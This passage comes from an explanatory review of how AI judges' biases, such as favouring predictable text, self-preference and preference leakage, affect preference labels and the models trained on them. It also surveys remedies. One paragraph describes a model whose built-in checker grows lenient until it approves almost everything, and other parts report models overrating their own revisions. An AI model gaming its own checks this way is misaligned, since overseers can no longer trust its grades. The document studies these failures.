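These numbers are only an illustration, and λ is probably much smaller for long answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, the predictability gap between a judge's own family and other families would be about 207 nats over 300 tokens. With λ = 0.05, that gap would decide almost every verdict, but the judges in that study favoured their own families only modestly. The study's estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation advantage is about 0.16 on the scale of q, which would lower A's chance only from 0.62 to 0.58.

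### Why asking again does not help

The judge in this example makes both random and systematic errors. Averaging its verdicts reduces the random error, which varies from one verdict to the next, but not the systematic error, which pushes every verdict on the pair in the same direction.

Suppose a developer collects 101 independent verdicts on the pair and stores the majority choice. Without the bias, each verdict favours A, the better response, with a probability of 0.62, and the majority is right about 99% of the time. With the bias, the probability is 0.44, and the majority is right only about one time in ten. A single biased verdict would be right 44% of the time, so collecting more verdicts makes the label less likely to be correct.

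Real judges gain little from repetition. Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from either 4 or 16 sampled explanations for each pair, and the choice changed agreement with people by no more than 0.4 percentage points. With 16 explanations at the highest temperature, agreement was 72.8%, below the 78.0% from a single explanation written without random sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that random sampling produced poorer explanations. *Constitutional AI* reports a small gain from averaging over five explanations, so repetition may remove some random error.

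Collecting more pairs does not remove a preference for predictable text either. Random mistakes on different pairs tend to cancel out, but this preference favours the same kind of response each time.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally correct such a bias. In the example, suppose people choose A 62% of the time and the judge chooses it 44% of the time. If people supply 1% of the labels, A still wins only about 44% of the time. People would have to supply about a third of the labels for A to win half the time. Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it.

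### Small differences in quality

The same bias distorts the preference labels more when the two responses are close in quality. In the table, the 15-nat difference and λ = 0.05 stay fixed while A's quality advantage varies.

| Quality gap | A's chance without the bias | A's chance with the bias | Majority of 101 biased verdicts picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 38% | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 44% | 10% |
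| 1 | 73% | 56% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | Over 99% |

Familiarity changes the expected winner only when its effect, 0.75 here, is larger than the quality gap. A weaker bias would change the expected winner in fewer pairs, still those closest in quality.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives examples of clear and unclear pairs from UltraFeedback. One prompt tells the model to respond with "OK". A response of "OK." scored 10, while one that agreed and then offered help scored 2. Familiarity is unlikely to reverse that label, but a slight preference for familiar wording could decide the pairs with the smallest score differences, which are much more ambiguous.

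Close pairs may also be common when one model writes all the candidates, since its answers to a prompt will often be about equally good. *Olmo 3* favors a varied pool of models for its judged pairs because the variety provides useful contrasts. It also reports that a first attempt to update the UltraFeedback recipe, with a better judge and newer models writing the answers, did not improve the result.

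### Filtering the pairs

Developers often discard pairs with similar scores, which removes many ambiguous cases. But they can only filter on the judge's score, which may combine quality and familiarity.

Suppose differences in quality and the effect of familiarity are unrelated, both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the effect of familiarity varies half as much as quality does. On average, familiarity then accounts for one-fifth of any score gap, or 0.2 of a gap of 1 and 0.4 of a gap of 2. As the gap grows from 1 to 2, the chance that the worse response has the higher score falls from about 4% to well under 1%.

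A minimum gap makes wrong labels rarer, but it also increases the average difference in familiarity between chosen and rejected responses. The LLM-jp-4 recipe limits differences in length for a similar reason, but does not limit differences in predictability.

A filter can also use the judge's verdict. *FinTrace* (2026), which covers AI agents for financial tasks, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to compare an agent's work with a reference solution, and keeps a pair only if the judge prefers the reference. This discards pairs in which the judge wrongly prefers the agent's work, rather than mislabelling them. But if the judge prefers familiar text, the reference will tend to be the more familiar text in the remaining pairs.

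One method uses predictability deliberately. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), the judge picks a winner, and the researchers then calculate the difference in average log-likelihood between the two responses. They use its absolute size, m, as a margin when training the reward model:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

The larger the margin m is, the further apart the reward model must score the two responses. The margin can't change which response wins, and it is just as large when the chosen response is the less predictable one. But using it treats a difference in predictability as a measure of how much better the winner is.

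### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that learned from one of the judge's relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the model that writes the training data the generator and the model that learns from it the student. They define three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- **Same model.** The judge itself wrote the student's training data.
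- **Inheritance.** Developers made one of the two by training the other further, or by training a model on the other's output.
- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes from one model line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions without earlier instruction training so that these student models wouldn't already have learned another model's style. The three large models then judged the students' answers to questions from two standard tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

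The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same students. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The mean is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the leakage score is the average of the two:

leakage score = ½ × [ (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 ] = 18.4%

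For evenly matched students, the score is roughly the difference between the two judges' win rates in percentage points. The table gives the average over both tests.

| Generators, also serving as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. Both judges read the same answers, so differences in the students' quality can't explain the scores. But we can't tell from the scores which judge is biased, or whether the two have different standards. Three annotators also compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the annotators' choices, and Llama favoured its own least. The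 effect is therefore well supported for Gemini 1.5 but much less so for the other two models.

Li and colleagues tested the other kinds of relatedness with Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
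| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the judge generated the training data for a new student. The judge's preference for the new student was almost as strong as for a student trained directly on the judge's own data, so the favoured traits passed through a second round of training.

The experiment most relevant to preference labels used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two responses, and the student models learned from those choices. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, an average of 5.2%. This suggests that a judge's preferences can pass to a student through labels alone, though much less strongly than through text the judge has written. The AlpacaEval score is small enough that it could be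 due to chance.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

Looking for answers that the judge wrote is one way to check for self-preference, but it misses leakage, because the student has a different name and often a different developer. Developers seldom disclose all their training data, so an outsider may not know that the judge and the student are connected. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of the generator's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

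When the three judges were shown single answers and asked whether their own student had written them, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. A small classifier trained on the students' answers correctly identified which of the three had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students had evidently learned recognisable patterns, but the judges didn't reliably connect these with themselves. This makes it hard to explain leakage by deliberate self-recognition.

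Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to find out which habits mattered. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing differences in style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing differences in formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%, and removing differences in wording lowered it to 11.2%. Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so these tests don't show whether the judges preferred the style because it was predictable to them.

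Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on public leaderboards by comparing AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT models' output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. This is weak evidence of leakage because it covers only three models and the leaderboards differ in many other ways.

Some training recipes make leakage possible. The LLM-jp-4 team used gpt-oss-120b to write most of the answers for an early stage of training and kept only those that the same model gave full marks. The team then used gpt-oss-120b to score the trained model's answers for preference pairs. A general bias toward the trained model would cancel out, because that model wrote all the candidates. But the candidate most like gpt-oss-120b's own writing could still have an advantage.

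Similarly, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses in about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and in a later stage it scored Olmo 3's answers to open-ended questions by default. Neither report measures whether this affected the scores.

### What researchers have measured

AI labels often differ from human ones. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 66.8% across four datasets. But people also disagree with one another, and their labels have biases too. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examined the human labels that contributed most to a preference for long answers in an Anthropic dataset. In those cases, people had often chosen responses with factual errors over relatively accurate ones.

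Most of the evidence that familiarity causes some of the disagreement comes from studies of evaluation. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how judges' preferences differed from human labels in several languages, then subtracted the same difference for six unrelated judges. Most judges still favoured models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used judges in training, found mixed results. Compared with other judges, Gemma and Llama favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on smaller Qwen models.

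*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of biased labels. It tested five trained reward models and found that they systematically reward or penalise text for resembling the writing of particular language models. But developers build reward models from language models, so this bias could come from the underlying model instead of the labels.

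*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) investigates whether imbalances in the training pairs explain why reward models overvalue features such as length and lists. No published study appears to have done the same for predictability, so nobody knows how many labels in a real preference dataset are wrong because the worse response was more familiar to the judge.

The LLM-jp-4 data would allow a direct test. The team has released its preference pairs, and gpt-oss-120b is an open model, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate how predictable each response was to the judge that scored it. People could then label a sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge usually favoured the more predictable response when it disagreed with the human labels, even between answers of similar length, that would be good evidence that familiarity had affected its labels.

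## What does training on such labels or scores do to a model?

Training on preference labels changes the probability a model assigns to each response. If the judge that produced the labels favours predictable text, the trained model will write such text more often. Some developers then use the new model as the judge for another round, which can repeat and strengthen the effect.

### Training with a penalty for change

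A policy trained only to earn high rewards can drift into strange text that exploits faults in the reward. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities, π, move away from those of the starting model, π₀:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the same divergence as in the analysis of likelihood metrics. For any prompt, the policy that maximises this objective is:

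π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where r(y) is the reward for response y. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one calculates the right-hand side for every response, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best one because the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and the policy in the formula. The divergence can't be below zero, so no other policy does better.

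Suppose two responses start out equally probable and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 1, training raises the probability of the higher-reward response from 0.50 to 0.52. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the probability rises to 0.73. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward therefore changes the model's behaviour a lot.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can aim for the same policy without a separate reward model because rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities:

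r(y) = β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from another's. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

Training lowers this loss by raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model. If a biased judge's labels follow the logistic model described earlier, DPO with unlimited labels would reach the same policy as training on the biased reward directly. Real training uses limited data and often stops early, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

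### Adding predictability to the reward

Suppose the reward is a response's quality, q(y), plus λ times its log-likelihood under the judge, whose probabilities are p(y):

r(y) = q(y) + λ × log p(y)

Since exp( (λ/β) × log p ) equals p raised to the power λ/β, the best policy becomes:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( q(y) / β ) × p(y)^(λ/β)

The last factor shifts the policy towards text that the judge finds predictable. If the judge and the starting model are the same, p(y) is π₀(y), and the two factors combine:

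π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + λ/β) × exp( q(y) / β )

Raising probabilities to a power above one makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller, so the outputs become less varied. With λ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the power is 1.5.

Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising these to the power 1.5 gives about 0.465 and 0.253, and dividing each by their total gives 0.65 and 0.35. The probabilities in later rounds depend on which models the developer replaces with the newly trained one between rounds. The table shows the first answer's probability.

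| Judge and starting model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model at first, both replaced each round | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Same model at first, only the starting model replaced | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Same model at first, only the judge replaced | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Different judge that gives the answers 0.4 and 0.6, only the starting model replaced | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

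If both models are replaced, the first answer eventually gets almost all the probability, although it is no better than the second. If only the judge is replaced, the penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, and the first answer's probability never exceeds 0.69. A different judge can increase variety for a while, as in the last row, but further rounds would move the policy towards the answer that judge rates highest.

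In this example the two answers are equally good, and the more predictable one gains only about 0.02 in reward, so a quality advantage of 0.02 for the other answer would cancel the effect in the first round. Long responses can differ in log-likelihood by much more. In the earlier example of a biased verdict, greater predictability gave the worse response a net lead of 0.25 in reward. With β = 0.1, training on that reward would multiply the odds of the model producing the worse response rather than the better one by exp(0.25 / 0.1), or about 12.

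### Typicality bias in human labels

Replacing the judge with people would not remove the problem if people also prefer predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they do, and call this preference typicality bias. They derived the same power formula, measuring how typical a response is by its likelihood under a model trained only to predict text.

To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of each response's correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then calculated each response's average log-likelihood under two large models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. An advantage of one standard deviation in log-likelihood raised a response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% with one model and 47% with the other.

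Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets using five smaller models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. They present this as evidence about human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, and another mixes human and AI labels.

Equal correctness is also not equal quality. Raters may have preferred some of the more predictable answers because they were clearer.

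The size of the effect on training is uncertain for another reason. The power formula uses a response's total log-likelihood, but Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias from the average per token. Their estimate with Llama was 0.57. If people respond to the average, the bias per nat of total log-likelihood is 0.57 divided by the number of tokens, n, and the power becomes:

1 + 0.57 / (n × β)

With β = 0.1, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer, which would raise the first answer in the example from 0.60 to 0.94 in a single round. For a 300-token answer, the power is 1.02, and the probability would stay at about 0.60. The measured bias could therefore better explain why a model keeps naming the same few US states than why it keeps telling similar stories. Zhang and colleagues show examples of both kinds of repetition. Their three ordinary samples of a story about a bear all begin with an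 old bear that "ambled through" the morning mist or the autumn forest.

Other researchers have measured large losses of variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) prompted models to choose among equally likely options. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. The study compared models before and after instruction training and traced the loss of variety to that training.

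Preference labels are unlikely to be the only cause. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that the collapse worsens at every stage of training after a model has learned to predict text. These stages normally include training on example answers, which involves no preference labels. The paper lists typicality bias and "sharpening" as proposed causes.

### Rewarding a model's confidence in its own output

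Sharpening means training a model to concentrate on the responses in which it already has most confidence. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study it as a possible way for models to improve without outside feedback. In the simplest version, the reward is the log-likelihood of the response under the model itself, with no separate term for quality. This is the formula above with q = 0 and λ = 1:

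π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.1, the power is 11, and a single round would raise an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.99. As β approaches zero, the policy gets closer to always giving the most probable response.

Training on such labels or scores can't add information that the model lacks. Huang and colleagues argue that it can still help, because a model can easily calculate the probability of a finished response, but searching for the most probable one may be very hard. If correct responses tend to be the probable ones, training the model to produce probable responses makes knowledge it already has easier to use.

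The researchers first tested this without training. From each model's 50 responses to a question, they kept the one with the highest log-likelihood. The tasks were mainly mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science questions. For every model and task, this method was more accurate than picking a response at random. On each task, at least one model also did better with this method than with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.

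They then trained two small models on the responses selected this way. Compared with the original models' accuracy under greedy decoding, accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, improved by 19.2% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 8.9% for Mistral-7B. Phi-3.5-Mini gained 12.5% on logic questions and 1.8% on elementary mathematics. These results are probably near the best the method can do, because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising without training and reported the best version of each model saved during training.

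Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses to choose from grew. Huang and colleagues attribute some of these drops to models that were too poor at the task for their likelihoods to be informative. They attribute others to selecting short responses, which have higher log-likelihoods but left out useful reasoning. Choosing by average log-likelihood per token, or by the most common final answer, generally produced larger gains.

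The same sharpening can therefore improve a model or make it worse. A question with one correct answer doesn't need variety, so concentrating on the most probable answer is harmless if that answer is right. But if the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, three rounds of replacing both models under the milder settings in the table would reduce its accuracy to 20%. For jokes or stories, sharpening discards good responses even when the most probable one is good.

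Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse repeated rounds in which the model serves as both judge and starting point. They summarise a model's confidence with a condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most probable response)

For a single prompt with two answers whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, κ is 1.67, and it falls to 1.54, 1.40 and 1.25 over three rounds. A κ of 1 means that the model always gives the same response to a prompt. Fu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the influence of a poor initial κ shrinks exponentially over the rounds, and they present this as an explanation of why self-rewarding succeeds. But they count an update as a failure when the new model gives its own most probable response a probability of one half or less. Neither this definition nor the reward depends on whether the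 response is correct. The proof is good evidence that repeated self-rewarding makes a model more consistent, but not that it makes the model more accurate.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model can also be trained on grades it writes for its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three grades out of 5, which the researchers averaged. They used the highest- and lowest-graded answers as the chosen and rejected responses for DPO, with β = 0.1. The newly trained model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

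GPT-4 compared the successive models on 256 prompts. The model from the first round of self-grading beat its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%. The next model beat that one in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. The models also became better at judging. On a separate set of human rankings, the three models, from first to last, ordered 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% of answer pairs correctly. So a judge's errors don't necessarily grow when it trains on its own labels, at least over two rounds.

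Yuan and colleagues also collected human ratings. Three annotators compared each answer with one from a baseline model on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and the researchers took the majority vote. The advantage over the baseline grew with each round. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and they didn't control for length. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the ratings. When they had GPT-4 compare answers, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, but again didn't adjust for length.

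*Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured neither variety nor the likelihood of the chosen responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether familiarity affected the grades. The grading prompt could have encouraged such an effect, because it told the model to award the fourth point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", which directly rewards writing like a model's.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found less encouraging results for self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own text without any training. The model keeps a revision only if it grades the revision higher than the previous version. They defined self-bias as the model's grade minus the true quality, averaged over the outputs. In the main test, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The grading scale ran from −25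 (worst) to 0 (no errors). The researchers estimated true quality with an automatic metric that compares each translation with a human reference.

Self-bias grew over ten rounds for all six models. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their revisions steadily better grades, but the metric showed no improvement in quality. Human ratings of 50 Yoruba translations gave a similar result, although they came from a single annotator:

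| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

In one example, the source sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both GPT-4 and the human rater scored −11. The second revision, "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", was tidier but still wrong. The rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0. Revision typically improved the wording. By another automatic metric, it made translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini more fluent and easier to understand.

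Self-bias would have grown even if the models had no preference for their own writing. If a judge makes random errors, keeping only the revisions it grades higher also keeps the ones it happened to overrate. The same applies when a judge picks the best of many candidates. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, Llama 2 7B's self-bias on the selected translation rose from 8.75 to 20.9, and Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5.

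Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem because it involves no selection. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals on average. After paraphrasing, self-bias rose for all three models, mainly because the paraphrases were worse and the models' scores did not reflect this. This is evidence of a real preference for text in a model's own style. The study did not train any model on the selected translations, so it shows that such a method would produce flawed training data, but not how that data would affect a trained model.

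Training can also change the judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a network that both writes responses and checks them against a list of requirements, with training updating both abilities at once. With a separate checker, the policy can raise its reward only by writing responses that the checker scores higher. When both share a network, rewards also rise if the checker becomes more lenient, and ordinary training doesn't favour better responses over more lenient checking. The checker can end up approving almost everything, a failure the paper calls "always-yes collapse". The paper adds that a model may be most overconfident when checking the responses it produces most easily.

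### Labels from a separate judge

A separate judge avoids this shared-network problem but can still pass on its biases. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to reduce formulaic phrasing, using GLM-5.3-Flash to label pairs of short Chinese essays written by a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The judge labeled every pair twice, in opposite orders and in separate sessions, and Qian used only the pairs that got the same verdict both times. The essays in a pair differed in length by at most 100 characters.

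After DPO on 89 pairs, the trained model won 18 of 24 blind comparisons with the original on held-out prompts, lost 2 and tied 4. It also did well in the 16 comparisons where the two essays were of similar length. Measured repetition fell to zero, which is some evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on the judge. But GLM-5.3-Flash also judged the blind comparisons, so they show that the model learned to write essays that this judge favors. Qian notes that the judge's agreement with human preferences remains unconfirmed.

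A second run with 240 pairs had the side effect of shrinking the median essay from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of its pairs, and training exaggerated this modest preference. Restricting the training pairs to essays within 30 characters of each other didn't fully prevent the shrinkage. Qian suggests this is because the conversational style the judge preferred also tends to be brief.

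This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a bias in AI labels can change a model's behaviour, but that bias concerns length. A preference for familiar text would be harder to notice because it has no single visible sign like a 75-character essay.

### Rewarding the probability of a trusted answer

Likelihood can also be a reward without favouring the model's own wording. The model can write out its reasoning on a question and then be rewarded according to the probability it gives to a reference answer from the training data, which it did not write. Similarly, the text-to-reference direction of BARTScore measures how predictable the evaluated text makes a human reference.

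Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a version called VeriFree. In ordinary training on checkable questions, the model writes reasoning z and an answer, and a program or another model, called a verifier, gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the only acceptable answer is the string y*, the average reward for a piece of reasoning is just the probability that the model writes y* next:

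average reward = P(y* | question, z)

VeriFree uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward for the reasoning that precedes it. If that probability is 0.8 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the first gets eight times the reward. The method doesn't need to sample or check an answer. It has the same training aim as pass-or-fail rewards, but the signal is less noisy.

Training also teaches the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning. Some earlier methods train this equally strongly however bad the reasoning was. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning arrives at 7 apples when the answer is 6, and training the model to write "6" anyway teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree weights this part of the training by the probability the model gives the reference answer, so this part has little effect after poor reasoning.

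The VeriFree paper trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions and compared its method with training that used a separate verifier model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Before training | With a verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

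Both methods produce large gains over the untrained models, with only small differences between them. VeriFree doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, so nothing in the reward preserves its variety. *Sample What You Say* notes that variety also falls in reinforcement learning for reasoning more generally, so scoring a trusted answer removes one cause of collapse but leaves others.

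VeriFree's main weakness is its assumption that an answer has one acceptable wording. If the reference is "8/5", reasoning that leads the model to write "1.6" receives little reward, although the two answers are equal. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset improved results slightly. The researchers trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. With longer references, good and bad reasoning would both receive almost no reward, because a 100-token answer with an average token probability of about 0.8 has a total probability of around two in ten billion.

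*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward less sensitive to wording by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so a single unexpected synonym can't drive the reward close to zero. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products differ by a factor of five, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

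They also subtract the score that the reference gets when the model answers without reasoning:

reward = (average probability with reasoning) − (average probability without reasoning)

Negative values become zero. The reward measures what the reasoning added, so a common phrase that the model would have predicted anyway gets almost no reward. This removes much of the advantage that familiar reference answers would otherwise have under a likelihood reward.

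Yu and colleagues used their method to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The model's average accuracy over seven tests rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.0% for a method that uses a separate verifier model. VeriFree reached 49.4% in their reproduction. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that VeriFree roughly matches training with a verifier, though the two studies used different starting models and training questions. Yu and colleagues' method also improved models from the Llama and Gemma families.

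Later work has found limits to both methods. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards based on probabilities with rewards based on their logarithms. On questions with checkable answers, all the likelihood rewards did better than pass-or-fail rewards when the model wrote 32 attempts per question. But VeriFree's reward, like the pass-or-fail one, left models with very poor perplexity. A probability reward is almost the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or zero, whereas a log-probability reward is far lower for zero. Training on probabilities therefore did little to stop models from putting nearly all their probability on one answer.

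*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that the reward also becomes less informative as reasoning gets longer. The probability of the reference answer separates good reasoning from bad less well, and different attempts receive more similar rewards. The original experiments both capped the model's output at about 3,000 tokens during training, so they would not have revealed this at the lengths newer reasoning models often reach.

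## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to reduce self-preference by replacing the judge, changing the question they ask it, adjusting its scores, or adjusting the training that uses those scores. Several of these steps work without human help. But developers need human labels to tell a bias towards familiar text from a correct preference for better text, and AI feedback was meant to avoid the expense of those labels.

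### Another judge, or several

The cheapest remedy is to use a judge from a model family that wrote none of the responses. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one family for evaluation. This doesn't make each verdict more expensive, but the reserved family can't be used to write responses, even if it would write the best ones. They also warn that some bias may remain because models' training data overlap. Changing the judge also helps little if the text is predictable to most models.

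A panel combines several judges so that their individual preferences partly cancel out. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested this on image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and then rated all the captions. The researchers put the judges' average ratings on a common scale, then compared each judge's rating of its own captions with the average judge's rating of them, measuring the difference in standard deviations. All twelve judges rated their own captions higher than the average judge did.

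Their panel, Pomms, is a weighted combination of judges. They added judges one at a time and fitted the weights to about 26,000 human ratings. The table shows judges that rated captions without a reference. The last two columns give Kendall correlations with human ratings on two test sets.

| Judge | Self-preference score | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 3.03 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
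| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 0.561 | 0.615 |
| Pomms, three models | 0.45 | 0.566 | 0.627 |
| Pomms, five models | 0.15 | 0.564 | 0.590 |

Koyama and colleagues emphasise the five-model version because its self-preference score is closest to zero. The three-model version looks like the better choice, since it agrees with people more than GPT-4o does on both test sets and needs fewer queries per caption than the five-model version. Some of the fall in self-preference also comes from how the score is defined. It measures distance from the average judge, and a combination of judges will usually be close to that average even if all of them are biased.

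Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct each judge separately, using agreement among judges in place of human labels. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. The verdicts fed into Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a rating after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed at 32. If a model expected to win 75% of the time loses, its rating falls by 24 points. UDA trains a small neural network to adjust K and the result for each comparison. If the network replaced the 0 in this example with 0.4 and kept K at 32, the rating would fall by only 11 points. The network bases these adjustments partly on how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the prompt, and it is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer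 to the average across all ten judges.

On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81, but averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave 0.89. UDA's advantage is that, after training, it can correct one judge without needing the others' ratings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can make an unusually good judge slightly worse by moving its ratings closer to those of the other judges, and that it may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

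One of their experiments shows why agreement among judges is a risky goal. When they removed the comparison with the judge's own answer, the judges' ratings became even more alike, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

### Why extra judges add so little

Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they share, just as averaging one judge's repeated verdicts doesn't remove its own. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

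effective judges = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × ρ )

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/ρ.

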